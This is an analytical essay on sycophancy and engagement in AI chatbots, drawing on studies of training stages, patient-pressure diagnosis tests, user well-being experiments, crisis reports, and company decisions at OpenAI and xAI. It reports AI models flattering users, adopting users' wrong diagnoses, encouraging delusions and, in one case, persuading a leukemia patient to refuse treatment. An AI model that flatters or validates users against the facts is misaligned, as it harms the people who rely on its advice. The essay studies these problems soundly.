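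Whether a proof is checkable also depends on the reader. A proof that a student can't follow is a credence good for her, even if it is an experience good for her teacher, who can check it. Checking the mathematics doesn't prevent other kinds of flattery. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) gives the example of a model that calls a question "truly insightful" and then correctly answers 18 − 12 = 6.

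### Results that arrive late

In medicine, patients may be able to check the result only after the harm is done. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) describes Joe Riley, an elderly man with leukemia. An AI convinced him that he had a rare complication and that his oncologist's treatment would make it worse. His son contacted two doctors who had written a study that the AI cited, and both contradicted the AI. Riley still trusted the AI more and refused treatment until it was too late, and he died of the cancer.

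The researchers then tested nine models on 1,391 cases with a simulated patient, who insisted on a particular diagnosis over three messages without adding any symptoms. When the diagnosis was wrong, the models adopted it 23% of the time on average, and 32% of the time when it was a plausible alternative to the right one. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the models behind the free versions of two popular assistants, adopted the plausible alternatives least often, at 11% and 16%. But GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 42% of those conversations, usually to one that neither it nor the patient had first proposed. A patient who looked up the final diagnosis would find that it was wrong but see no obvious sign of flattery.

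Investors get a clear number but an unclear cause. Suppose an assistant's habit of endorsing its user's hunches costs her two percentage points of return a year, and luck moves her result by about ten points in a typical year. By the usual statistical standard, she would need

(2 × 10 / 2)² = 100 years

of results to tell the assistant's effect from chance. Until then, she can reasonably put a bad year down to the market.

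Much of the advice people ask for is of this delayed kind. In Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), health made up 27% of about 38,000 requests for guidance, careers 26% and personal finance 11%, compared with 12% for relationships. Claude was most sycophantic about relationships and spirituality, where results are hardest to check, which fits the hypothesis. Pushback from users could explain only a little of the higher rate for relationships. People pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, against an average of 15% elsewhere, and Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. The extra pushback would therefore add only about half a percentage point to the rate of sycophancy. A better alternative explanation is that the model gets only one side of a quarrel.

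### Whether frankness carries over from code to quarrels

Many companies sell one model for both programming and personal advice. They train it partly with verifiable rewards, where a program marks each answer right or wrong, for example by running the code, regardless of whether anyone liked the answer. If this training made models franker in general, programmers' demand for working code would also protect people seeking marriage advice from flattery.

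Yang, Zehr and colleagues compared training stages and found that most sycophancy was present before preference training. They also measured sycophancy in two models before and after a final stage with verifiable rewards. The table gives the scores in percent.

| Test | OLMo 3, before | OLMo 3, after | Tülu 3, before | Tülu 3, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer under pressure | 63.8 | 67.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
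| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 81.8 | 93.5 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Social sycophancy | 87.9 | 86.8 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Neither model became noticeably franker, even about facts. The only decrease in sycophancy was about one point, and OLMo 3 agreed with users' opinions much more often afterward. The models are small, and no comparison group received a different final training stage, so verifiable rewards themselves may not have caused the increase. But the result does not support the hope that frankness carries over.

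Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested models on moral questions, including one in which a user had put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. They supplied the model's first verdict themselves, had the user object, and measured how much more often the model changed its verdict than it did after a neutral remark. They compared two training routes that started from the same OLMo 3 base model. The route that produced a reasoning model made it give in more often, and the route that produced an ordinary assistant made it give in less, though both changes were modest, at 15 percentage points or less. More training in reasoning clearly didn't guarantee firmer moral judgment, but the two routes differ in several stages, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checkable tasks.

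Under the Price equation, training can select against agreement only if agreement varies and goes with lower rewards. If the user gives no opinion on a mathematics problem, the model has nothing to agree with, so rewarding correct answers puts no direct pressure on sycophancy. Checkable tasks can even teach sycophancy. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on greatest common divisor problems in which the user always proposed the correct answer. Such models learn to confirm users' answers in general, including wrong ones. To train against sycophancy, developers would need to include problems in which the user confidently proposes a wrong answer.

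Knowing the answer doesn't necessarily stop a model from giving in to a user either. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly models favored their answers to multiple-choice questions before a user objected. When the objection named an alternative, most of the fully trained models gave up answers they had strongly favored about as often as answers they had weakly favored.

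Sycophancy about facts may also have a different cause from sycophancy about people. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) told four leading models either that the user would see their answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false claim swayed the models about equally in both cases, which suggests that they were giving the claim too much weight as evidence rather than trying to please anyone. Correcting this has a drawback for users such as programmers, who need a model to change its mind when they point out a real bug. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%, but when a credible source made the suggestion, the rates were 27% and 98%. Half of these suggestions were correct, so the model that resisted users better was also worse at accepting good corrections.

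Some evidence points the other way. Parikh put 38 models under social pressure in scenarios that ranged from a user who insisted that 5 × 9 = 54 to one who wanted praise for quitting a job to trade stocks. The oldest third of the models gave in 43% of the time, compared with 23% for models released since mid-2025. Newer models have generally been trained more on checkable tasks, but they also differ in size, data and direct training against sycophancy, so we can't tell from the trend which change made them less likely to give in.

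Anthropic trained Claude directly against sycophancy, starting with relationship advice, which users can't check. It wrote artificial conversations about relationships, modeled on the kinds of pushback that had made Claude give in, and had another copy of Claude grade the answers against the company's written principles. Claude Opus 4.7 then showed half the sycophancy of Opus 4.6 in relationship advice, and sycophancy also fell across the other kinds of personal guidance. Anthropic changed many things between the two models and doesn't claim that this training caused the improvement. It also didn't measure users' reactions, so the result doesn't show whether people came back less often when Claude disagreed with them more about their relationships.

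## Should demand be judged by what users choose or by what they want on reflection?

Suppose that people do come back less often to a new model that disagrees with them about their relationships. Their revealed choice, meaning what they actually do, favors the old model. But the drop in visits could even be a good sign for their reflective interest, meaning what they would want after informed thought, because people who got sound advice may have had less reason to come back. Usage figures alone would not show whether the drop was good or bad for them.

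### Why people choose what they wouldn't want on reflection

Economists have traditionally trusted choices more than words. Murray Rothbard's *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* argues that people's actual choices show what they value most. Surveys are less reliable because people may give answers that make them look good. But Fanciullo's *On Sense and Preference* argues that "preference" has two senses, one tied to choice and the other to welfare, and that welfare economists have reached a deadlock because they don't distinguish them.

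What users choose can differ from what they want on reflection for at least four reasons. A user may act on impulse, as when she means to stop at eleven and is still typing at one. She may act out of habit, as when she opens the assistant after every quarrel although it stopped helping months ago. She may lack information, as when a bakery owner is pleased with an answer that mistakes her revenue for profit. Or the product may have changed her tastes, so that after months with an endlessly patient companion, her friends seem like hard work. Time to think helps with impulse and habit, and facts help with missing information. Neither helps much when the product has changed her tastes, because she will judge it by her new tastes.

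### Wanting to want

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt supplied a vocabulary for such conflicts in his 1971 paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. According to course notes from Pomona College, a first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as talk to a chatbot tonight, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a first-order desire. A second-order volition is a desire that a particular first-order desire be the one that moves a person to act. Frankfurt illustrates the difference between the last two with a doctor who wants to feel his addicted patients' cravings in order to understand them, but doesn't want to become an addict.

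Notes from MIT OpenCourseWare summarize Frankfurt's best-known case, the unwilling addict. She wants the drug but also wants not to take it, and she wants the second desire to win. A "wanton" addict has the same two desires but no preference between them. Levine's *freedom of the will or freedom from the will?* quotes Frankfurt's standard for free will, that a person is "free to want what he wants to want".

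An unwilling addict, a wanton and someone who wholeheartedly approves of the habit might each talk to a chatbot for two hours a night, and their usage logs would look identical. Many #keep4o campaigners seem to approve of their attachment, since they defended it in public and at length, so it would be wrong to treat them as addicts who wish they could stop. But people can approve of a desire that rests on a mistake. The bakery owner may fully endorse her wish for an encouraging assistant and still be wrong about her profits. Frankfurt's test is therefore better at detecting conflicts caused by impulse and habit than at detecting missing information or tastes that a product has shaped.

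### How engagement misreads a person of two minds

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that she loves chips, so he refills the bowl, but she is hoping he will put it somewhere else. If she had eaten that much salad instead, he would have been right to refill it.

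They turn this into a model of someone using an online platform. Her reflective self decides whether to visit and gets value v from each item, such as a post or a video. While she is there, she gives up W, the value of what she could be doing instead. After each item, there is a chance q that her reflective self still wants more. Her impulsive self simply reacts, and with probability p it carries her on to the next item whether or not her reflective self has had enough. If she visits, the expected length of her session is

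1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p),

and its expected net value to her reflective self is

(v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p).

In each formula, the first term covers the time she is glad to spend, and the second covers the time she stays only on impulse. To apply the model to a chatbot, let each item be one exchange of messages, and suppose v is 2 and W is 1.

| Chance that she still wants more (q) | Chance that impulse carries her on (p) | Exchanges per visit | Net value to her |
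|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 5 | +5 |
| 80% | 80% | 9 | +1 |
| 80% | 83.3% | 10 | 0 |
| 90% | 0% | 10 | +10 |

She has ten exchanges with each of the last two chatbots, but one is worth 10 to her and the other is worth nothing. A company that sees only the length of her visits can't tell them apart. An assistant that ends every answer with an offer to do more might be increasing either the length of her visits or their value to her.

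If p rises above 83.3% in the third case, a visit leaves her worse off, and on reflection she stops visiting altogether. The company would see engagement climb steadily and then drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can vary only the pull of its content, the setting that maximizes engagement leaves the user with no net benefit. The platform in their model tries to make users happy but fails because it assumes that longer visits mean happier people.

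### Two bots

The same problem arises across separate sessions. In a hypothetical example with two bots, A and B, the user loses 3 units of time in each session with either bot. After each session there is a fixed chance s of another, so the expected number of sessions is 1 / (1 − s).

| | Bot A | Bot B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a session | 5 | 2 |
| Chance of another session | 50% | 90% |
| Expected sessions | 2 | 10 |
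| Expected net value | 2 × (5 − 3) = +4 | 10 × (2 − 3) = −10 |

Bot B gets five times as much use as Bot A but leaves its user worse off. A company that compared the bots by number of sessions would keep B and drop A.

In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, though, Bot B would have no users, because the reflective self foresees the loss and stays away. Bot B can keep its users only if they misjudge it or if they also start sessions on impulse. Suppose a user loses track of time and thinks the time a session takes is worth 1 unit to her instead of 3. She will expect 2 × (5 − 1) = +8 from Bot A and 10 × (2 − 1) = +10 from Bot B, and will choose Bot B, believing it is better for her.

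For some people, the time a session takes really is worth only 1 unit, because they would otherwise have an empty evening. Bot B is better for them, at +10 against +8. In this example, B is better for anyone whose time is worth less than 1.25 units a session and worse for anyone whose time is worth more. The same bot can therefore be good for a housebound widower and bad for a student with friends down the hall, so high use is evidence of neither benefit nor harm.

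### The OpenAI and MIT studies

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab looked for such a gap in a study of ChatGPT's ordinary users and a month-long experiment, reported in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025).

For the first study, the researchers ran automatic classifiers over more than three million conversations to detect emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the model using a pet name. They also analyzed 4,076 responses to a survey that popped up in ChatGPT. They compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's voice mode with "power users", who had ranked among the top 1,000 for voice messages on at least one day. Most of the roughly 6,000 power users rarely or never triggered a given classifier. The cues appeared regularly only in the top tenth, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations.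 An average over all users would hide these people. But the survey covered only people who chose to answer it, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the model had made anyone more emotional or whether something else had, such as a divorce.

The researchers recruited 2,539 people for the experiment and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Only 981, or 39%, finished. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, practical topics or no set topic. They did not randomize how much people used ChatGPT, and no group went without it.

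On average, participants ended the month less lonely but also socializing less. The study had no group that didn't use a chatbot, so we can't say whether ChatGPT caused either change. The heaviest users became more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and socialized less than before. The two-bot example predicts this pattern, but people who chose to use ChatGPT more may already have been becoming more dependent and less social. Phang and colleagues also found that people who were lonelier at the start had more emotional conversations.

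In the randomized part of the experiment, Phang and colleagues reported better outcomes for voice than for text after adjusting for time spent. This adjustment can bias the comparison because the assigned version can itself change how long people stay, so people who spent the same time with different versions are no longer randomly assigned groups. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a revised account of the experiment, reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

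According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the study gave the safety researchers the idea of nudging people to take a break during very long sessions. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and OpenAI didn't act on the idea until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users. The colleagues had a point about the evidence, but a break reminder has little downside and leaves the choice with the user, so weak evidence may be enough to justify one.

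### Longer trials and the difference between wanting and liking

A 12-month survey of 2,149 people suggests that loneliness and chatbot use each increase the other. According to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, lonely people tended to turn to chatbots more for company or advice, and such use was followed by greater loneliness. On a broader measure of social connection, however, the survey found only the first link. There is also evidence of lasting benefit. Hedrih (2025), in *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*, describes severely lonely Chinese students whose loneliness eased after one, three and five months of using the companion app Replika.

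The French experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of use, because the researchers chose at random who would have personal conversations with a chatbot. Besides feeling lonelier, the chatbot group ate more meals alone and reported slightly more depressive feelings, according to Osmonbekov. Louis Fréget, one of the researchers, suggested that talking with AI may sometimes prolong brooding and make people less inclined to call somebody or go out. The experiment shows that people can enjoy using a chatbot without benefiting from it, but it provides less evidence about what users choose on their own, since the participants were following instructions.

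Kirk and colleagues tested whether wanting and liking can also diverge. Psychologists use "liking" for the pleasure of an experience and "wanting" for the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but in addiction people's desire for something can grow while they enjoy it less.

After the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the colder ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as ratings fell for the relationship-seeking versions and rose for the colder ones. People never rated the relationship-seeking versions as more helpful. Sadness at the end of conversations rose from week to week, and faster with the relationship-seeking versions. When the study ended, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI.

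The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British politics with the AI. Those who discussed personal matters relied on the AI more, and the gap grew over the month, yet they ended with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations. That difference is tiny, but it comes from a randomized comparison.

The evidence on wanting has limits. Participants had agreed to a session every weekday, so the trial measured how they felt about the AI but not whether they would have come back unprompted. Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when they were about to lose access, and people also feel sad when good things end. Compared with colder models, relationship-seeking models produced an estimated one extra case of wanting more and liking less for every 23 users, but this result is only borderline significant by the usual two-sided standard.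 When people had both a relationship-seeking model and personal topics, the estimate was one extra case for every 11 users, with stronger statistical support.

### What social media companies learned from clicks

Social media companies have been ranking posts by engagement for much longer. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. They then asked the users about each post, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

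Users preferred the algorithm's posts overall, but only by 0.06 standard deviations. They liked its political posts 0.18 standard deviations less than recent political posts, and the algorithm's were much angrier. Twitter's experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. So in politics, the company was giving people more of what held their attention, even though they said they liked it less.

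Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, looked into why. They compared the values that 715 American users said they held with the values expressed in their feeds on X (formerly Twitter). Posts from accounts that people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. For the values that the algorithm promoted, the correlation was −0.15. People's likes and reposts fitted their values much better than their replies did, probably because people often reply to object. According to published code, the algorithm could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The data on individual clicks came from only 149 people, so this explanation is more tentative than the finding of a mismatch.

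The lesson about replies applies to chatbots as well as feeds, even though a chatbot writes its own answers and doesn't promote strangers' angry posts. Someone who sends ten extra messages may be fascinated, or may be trying to get the assistant to admit a mistake. Scoring the assistant by message count would reward it in both cases.

### What reports of crises can show

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. One man came to believe he had invented a formula that would break the internet. Some of the people in such conversations returned daily, for many hours at a time, so they would have looked satisfied by OpenAI's measure of return visits.

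These cases are evidence that intense use and terrible outcomes can occur together, and the transcripts can show how a model encouraged a delusion. But the cases can't show how often this happens, because journalists find the ones that families and users report. They also can't show how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others, with some overlap.

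These percentages don't show whether ChatGPT caused users' distress, since people already in distress may turn to a chatbot because it is free and available at night. The figures are also sensitive to small errors. If OpenAI's detector wrongly flagged three in every 10,000 unaffected users, false alarms would account for about 0.03 of the 0.07 percentage points. However, mental health professionals told the Times that OpenAI may be understating the risk, since 5–15% of people may be prone to delusional thinking. That estimate counts people who might be vulnerable, whereas OpenAI's counts users who showed signs in one week.

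Trials of the usual size can't fill the gap. Among 981 participants, a rate of 0.07% would mean less than one person a week. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.07% to 0.08%, researchers would need about

16 × 0.00075 / 0.0001² = 1.2 million users

for each version of the model. Phang and colleagues think that people should knowingly opt in to experiments on their emotional well-being, which makes such numbers hard to reach. So a trial that finds no average harm is compatible with serious harm to a few people, and a list of tragedies is compatible with a benefit to most.

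### The objection that this is paternalism

Critics of judging demand by what users want on reflection ask who decides what that is. A company that overrides people's choices in the name of what they would choose if they were wiser can justify almost anything, including policies that serve its own legal interests. OpenAI's staff argued about this in 2020, before ChatGPT existed. Some employees worried about letting the companion app Replika use the company's models, while others replied that adults should be allowed to do what they wanted.

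Philosophers have raised related objections to the theory that a person's welfare consists in getting what she would want if she were informed. Fumagalli answers several of them in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, including the objections that the theory presupposes a perfectly rational agent inside each of us and that nobody can reconstruct what a person would want under ideal conditions. The second objection is especially a problem for a company that knows a user only through her messages.

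The best reply is that a company can't avoid choosing a standard. If it trains on thumbs-up ratings, it has decided, without the user's agreement, to count her verdict while reading but not her verdict a month later. Her reflective interest is defined by her own aims, so the company doesn't have to guess at it if it can ask her. A host who moves the chips because his guest asked him to isn't being paternalistic. Setting a limit on one's own use is also a choice, so even someone who judges demand only by what users do has reason to count it.

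This reply is a much stronger argument for asking people what they want than for overruling them. If someone knows the risks, has had time to think and still wants a flattering companion, the company has no reason to refuse her for her own sake. The question is harder when the product itself created the desire, like the desire for AI companionship that grew in Kirk's trial. Asking her before she starts avoids that influence, but she doesn't yet know what she is judging. By the time she has that experience, the product has already influenced what she wants.

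### Measures a company could use

OpenAI already prefers return visits to time spent. In the model of two minds, the reflective self decides whether to come back, which gives a reason for this preference. An earlier version of the paper by Milli and colleagues (2023) mentions a recommendation system that other researchers built on the same idea. But if habit or loneliness brings people back, return visits have the same fault as time spent. They are also easy to turn into a sales target. The memo that accompanied OpenAI's "Code Orange" in October 2025 included a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

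Three other measures come closer to reflective interest, and each is best at correcting for something different.

| Measure | How it might work for the bakery owner | Best at correcting for |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed rating | Six months later, the company asks her whether the advice served her well | Missing information |
| Choice in advance | Before she has a plan to defend, she asks the assistant to challenge any plan she brings | Impulse and habit |
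| Informed panel | People who know what bakeries cost to run judge the answer | Missing information and tastes the product has shaped |

Delayed ratings are the easiest to add. At a workshop that Milli and colleagues cite, 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that asking users about individual posts, and ranking partly by their answers, can improve retention. This suggests that a company can use such ratings without losing users. However, few people answer surveys, and those who have left the product don't answer at all. Suppose 600 of 1,000 users remain after six months and 80% of them are satisfied, but only 30% of the 400 who left would say the same. The survey result will be 80%, when the true figure for all 1,000 is 60%. Waiting also may not reverse a preference. After a month in Kirk's trial, people still found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging, though by a smaller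 margin.

A user who sets a time limit in advance isn't yet in a conversation she doesn't want to end, but she may misjudge what she'll need. Someone who plans to talk for ten minutes a day may have good reason to talk for two hours after a funeral. A company could let users override their limits and record both decisions. If a user often overrode her limit, the company could tell that her decisions conflicted, but not which was right.

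Informed panels can identify problems in a model's answers that users can't. OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 answers to people in serious distress, and they found 39–52% fewer undesirable answers from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. In the same month, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. Both assessments could be right, because the clinicians reviewed only difficult conversations, while users had conversations of every kind. But a company that judged the update by usage alone would have considered it a failure.

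Panel members also disagree with each other. OpenAI reports that its clinicians agreed on whether an answer was desirable 71–77% of the time. If half the answers were desirable, chance agreement would be 50%. Panel members also judge by their own values. A clinician can tell whether an answer feeds a delusion, but has no special knowledge of whether a lonely man should spend his evenings with a chatbot. Panels are therefore most useful for judging facts and dangers, while delayed ratings and advance choices suit questions about how a person wants to live.

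### Harm to other people

Even a perfect measure of what the user wants on reflection would leave out everyone else's interests. Suppose each of Bot A's two sessions harms the user's husband by 3 units, perhaps because the bot keeps taking her side against him. She gains 4 units, but he loses 6, so the couple together lose 2. If she cares about him, she will count some of his loss on reflection, but she won't count losses to people she dislikes or never meets.

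Milli and colleagues encountered this problem when they re-ranked the posts in each person's feed by what that person said they wanted to see. The new feeds contained less anger and less hostility toward the reader's own political side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same, so what readers wanted on reflection still included attacks on their opponents.

A chatbot that sides with its user in a quarrel may have a similar effect, since people who talked to such a chatbot became less willing to apologize. The other person in the quarrel doesn't rate the chatbot's answers, so a company would need a separate way to count that person's interests. For example, it could have a panel read the conversation on the absent person's behalf, or run tests in which both people in an invented dispute ask for advice and researchers check whether the two answers are compatible.

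Protecting other people may not reduce user approval much. OpenAI tested "safety summaries" as part of its work on helping ChatGPT recognize signs of self-harm or harm to others that build up over time. Users showed no meaningful preference between everyday answers with and without the summaries. Preventing violence is an easier case than responding to a one-sided account of a marriage, though, because few users want help with violence and most would accept the safeguard.

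Milli and colleagues also tried a gentler rule that put the less hostile post first when a reader had rated two posts equally. This greatly reduced hostile content compared with Twitter's own feed. Similarly, when two answers serve a user equally well, an assistant could choose the one that is fairer to the person she is complaining about. The user loses nothing under that rule, but it doesn't apply when she would like the fairer answer less, even after thinking it over.

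## Can one company hold back when its rivals sell warmth?

If an assistant gives a user the fairer answer when she wanted a more flattering one, she may switch to a competitor. A company that wants to limit flattery therefore has to predict what its competitors will do as well as what its users want. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, helps show when the company can do this without losing too many users.

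### A game with invented payoffs

Suppose two companies sell equally capable assistants. Each can either sell warmth, meaning it makes its assistant as affectionate and agreeable as users will reward, or hold back wherever it thinks extra warmth would bring sycophancy or unhealthy attachment. The payoffs cover everything a company cares about, including profit, reputation and its own principles.

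If both hold back, each gets 10. If both sell warmth, each gets 8, because neither gains an advantage and both products are worse by the companies' own standards. If only one sells warmth, it gets 12 and the other gets 6. The first row of the table shows one company's options in this game, and the other rows change a single feature of it.

| Game | If the rival holds back | If the rival sells warmth | Best choice |
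|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Hold back 10, sell 12 | Hold back 6, sell 8 | Sell warmth either way |
| Holding back alone pays 9 | Hold back 10, sell 12 | Hold back 9, sell 8 | Do the opposite of the rival |
| Selling warmth costs 3 | Hold back 10, sell 9 | Hold back 6, sell 5 | Hold back either way |

The original game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each company gets two points more by selling warmth, whatever its rival does, so both sell it and get 8 points each, although each would prefer the 10 it would get if both held back.

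In the second game, some customers want a franker assistant and go to the only company that offers one. The market then splits into a warm company and a restrained one, and neither gains by switching strategies. The restrained company can hold back, but this protects only its own customers, and the people most drawn to flattery are probably using the other assistant.

The third game returns to the original payoffs but subtracts 3 points from a company that sells warmth, to represent court damages, fines or lost trust. Any penalty above 2 would have the same effect, and the penalty doesn't have to be certain, since a 10% chance of losing 30 points also averages to a loss of 3. But both companies have to face it. If only one does, that company holds back and gets 6 while its rival sells warmth and gets 12.

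Companies also choose again with every release, which can make restraint easier. Suppose each holds back until the other sells warmth, and sells warmth itself from then on. The first to sell warmth gains two points once and loses two points in every later round, so it ends up no better off if it values each round at least half as much as the one before. Restraint lasts only if companies can tell when a rival's assistant has become warmer, and it gets harder to maintain as more companies enter the market.

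To tell which game it is in, a company needs to estimate how many users it would lose and how many it would attract by holding back, and how likely and how large the penalty for selling warmth is for itself and for its rivals. The temptation to sell warmth may also be smaller than the original game assumes. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants did not prefer the more sycophantic chatbot. If users in general are like them, the payoff of 12 falls toward 10 and there is hardly a dilemma.

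### OpenAI after the "Code Orange" memo

OpenAI held back when it made GPT-5 less validating, then made some concessions after users protested. The change did improve safety. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the child-safety group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o in October 2025 and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation.

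That same month, Nick Turley wrote in the "Code Orange" message about the safer version's poor reception that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". The accompanying goal was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This is close to how a company in the original game would reason, since restraint had hurt the company, competitors made the harm worse, and the response was to try to win users back.

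OpenAI then loosened some limits and tightened others. Altman said the company had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", so ChatGPT could be friendlier again, and he announced that it would allow erotica for verified adults from December. Meanwhile, OpenAI was adding break reminders, searching conversations for signs of suicide and self-harm, and alerting parents when their children seemed to be planning to hurt themselves. A company can thus offer most users a warmer product while adding safeguards against the worst outcomes for a few.

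The erotica plan is the clearest test of whether a company can hold back, because OpenAI shelved it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), drawing on Financial Times reporting, OpenAI moved the launch from December to the first quarter of 2026 and in March postponed it indefinitely. Engineers had trouble getting the models to write explicit material without producing scenes of illegal acts. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reports that the company's advisory council on well-being had unanimously opposed the plan in January, partly because it expected users to become emotionally dependent.

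Checking ages was another problem. OpenAI had promised that ChatGPT would treat users as under 18 whenever it couldn't confidently confirm their age, but the businessman Mark Cuban predicted that parents wouldn't trust the filter and that the plan would "backfire hard" (Fortune, 2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* supports his doubts, reporting that the system misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. With 100 million underage users a week, that would be 12 million minors.

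Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". In terms of the game, they thought that selling this kind of warmth would earn only slightly more than holding back and could bring a large penalty. Engadget adds that investors were concerned partly because of the scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, which had produced fake nude images of real people. That scandal made the danger easier to see, whereas in the original game a rival that sells warmth gives a company no reason to hold back.

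However, erotica is easier to give up than flattery. It is a separate, clearly named feature that investors and advisers can object to before launch, while a slightly too agreeable manner runs through the whole product and has no launch date. The Next Web notes that smaller and less scrutinized companies already serve the market for erotica. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it would do long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reports that the feature still had no launch date in September 2026.

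OpenAI has gone further for teenagers. In August 2026 it launched a version of ChatGPT for users it identifies as 13 to 17, which isn't allowed to suggest that it has personal feelings for the user. Elgan (2026) argues in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* that by doing this, OpenAI has admitted that it can switch off harmful features and leaves them on for adults because they are profitable. The launch suggests that the change is technically possible, but it doesn't establish the motive, since a company might also leave such features on because it thinks adults should decide for themselves.

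A stated limit doesn't always work either. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media tested the teen version and found that some of the promised guardrails weren't working. A company that announces restraint but doesn't deliver it may keep users that real restraint would have driven away, and may also gain some trust, at least until testing reveals the failure.

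In September 2026, OpenAI also decided not to release an entire model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns rather than warmth, saying it "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026)). Competitive pressure evidently doesn't force companies to release every model they develop.

### xAI's companions

xAI made the opposite choice. On July 14, 2025, Musk announced animated companions for paying subscribers to Grok, as Gizmodo reported. The best known is Ani, a flirtatious character drawn in the style of Japanese animation. A Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, obtained the companions' instructions. Ani's told it to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION" and to be extremely jealous. Another companion's asked for a connection that leaves people "breathless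 and wanting more right now".

Two people told the reporters that Musk repeatedly promoted a new measure in meetings, "user active seconds", which tracks how long people spend talking with the chatbot. Unlike the return visits that OpenAI prefers to count, it increases when conversations run longer, regardless of what users get from them.

xAI wrote the aim into Ani's instructions, so unintended drift isn't needed to explain its behavior. Ani also shows that a model can be engaging without being sycophantic. A jealous companion that shouts at its user isn't agreeing with him, but it may still hold his attention.

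Camille Carlton of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns for safer products, told The New York Times in *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions* that companies know "emotional attachment means more engagement and more market share". Grok's figures offer only mixed support for her claim.

| Measure | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly users of Grok features | 89 million at the end of 2025, 117 million on March 31, 2026 | A filing by SpaceX, which bought xAI |
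| App downloads | More than 20 million in January 2026, 8.3 million in April | AppMagic, an analysis firm |
| Paid adoption among US consumers and workers who use AI | 0.174% in the second quarter of 2026 | A survey by Recon Analytics |

The first row comes from EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March* (2026), and the other two come from IBTimes UK's *'OpenAI Is Coke, Grok Is RC Cola'*. Users grew by 31% in three months, but X builds Grok into its social network, so the total may include many people who never open the chatbot's own app. IBTimes UK treats the fall in downloads as a sign that the surge didn't produce loyalty. That may be right, but downloads measure new installations, so they would also fall if most people who wanted the app already had it. Retention figures could show which explanation is correct.

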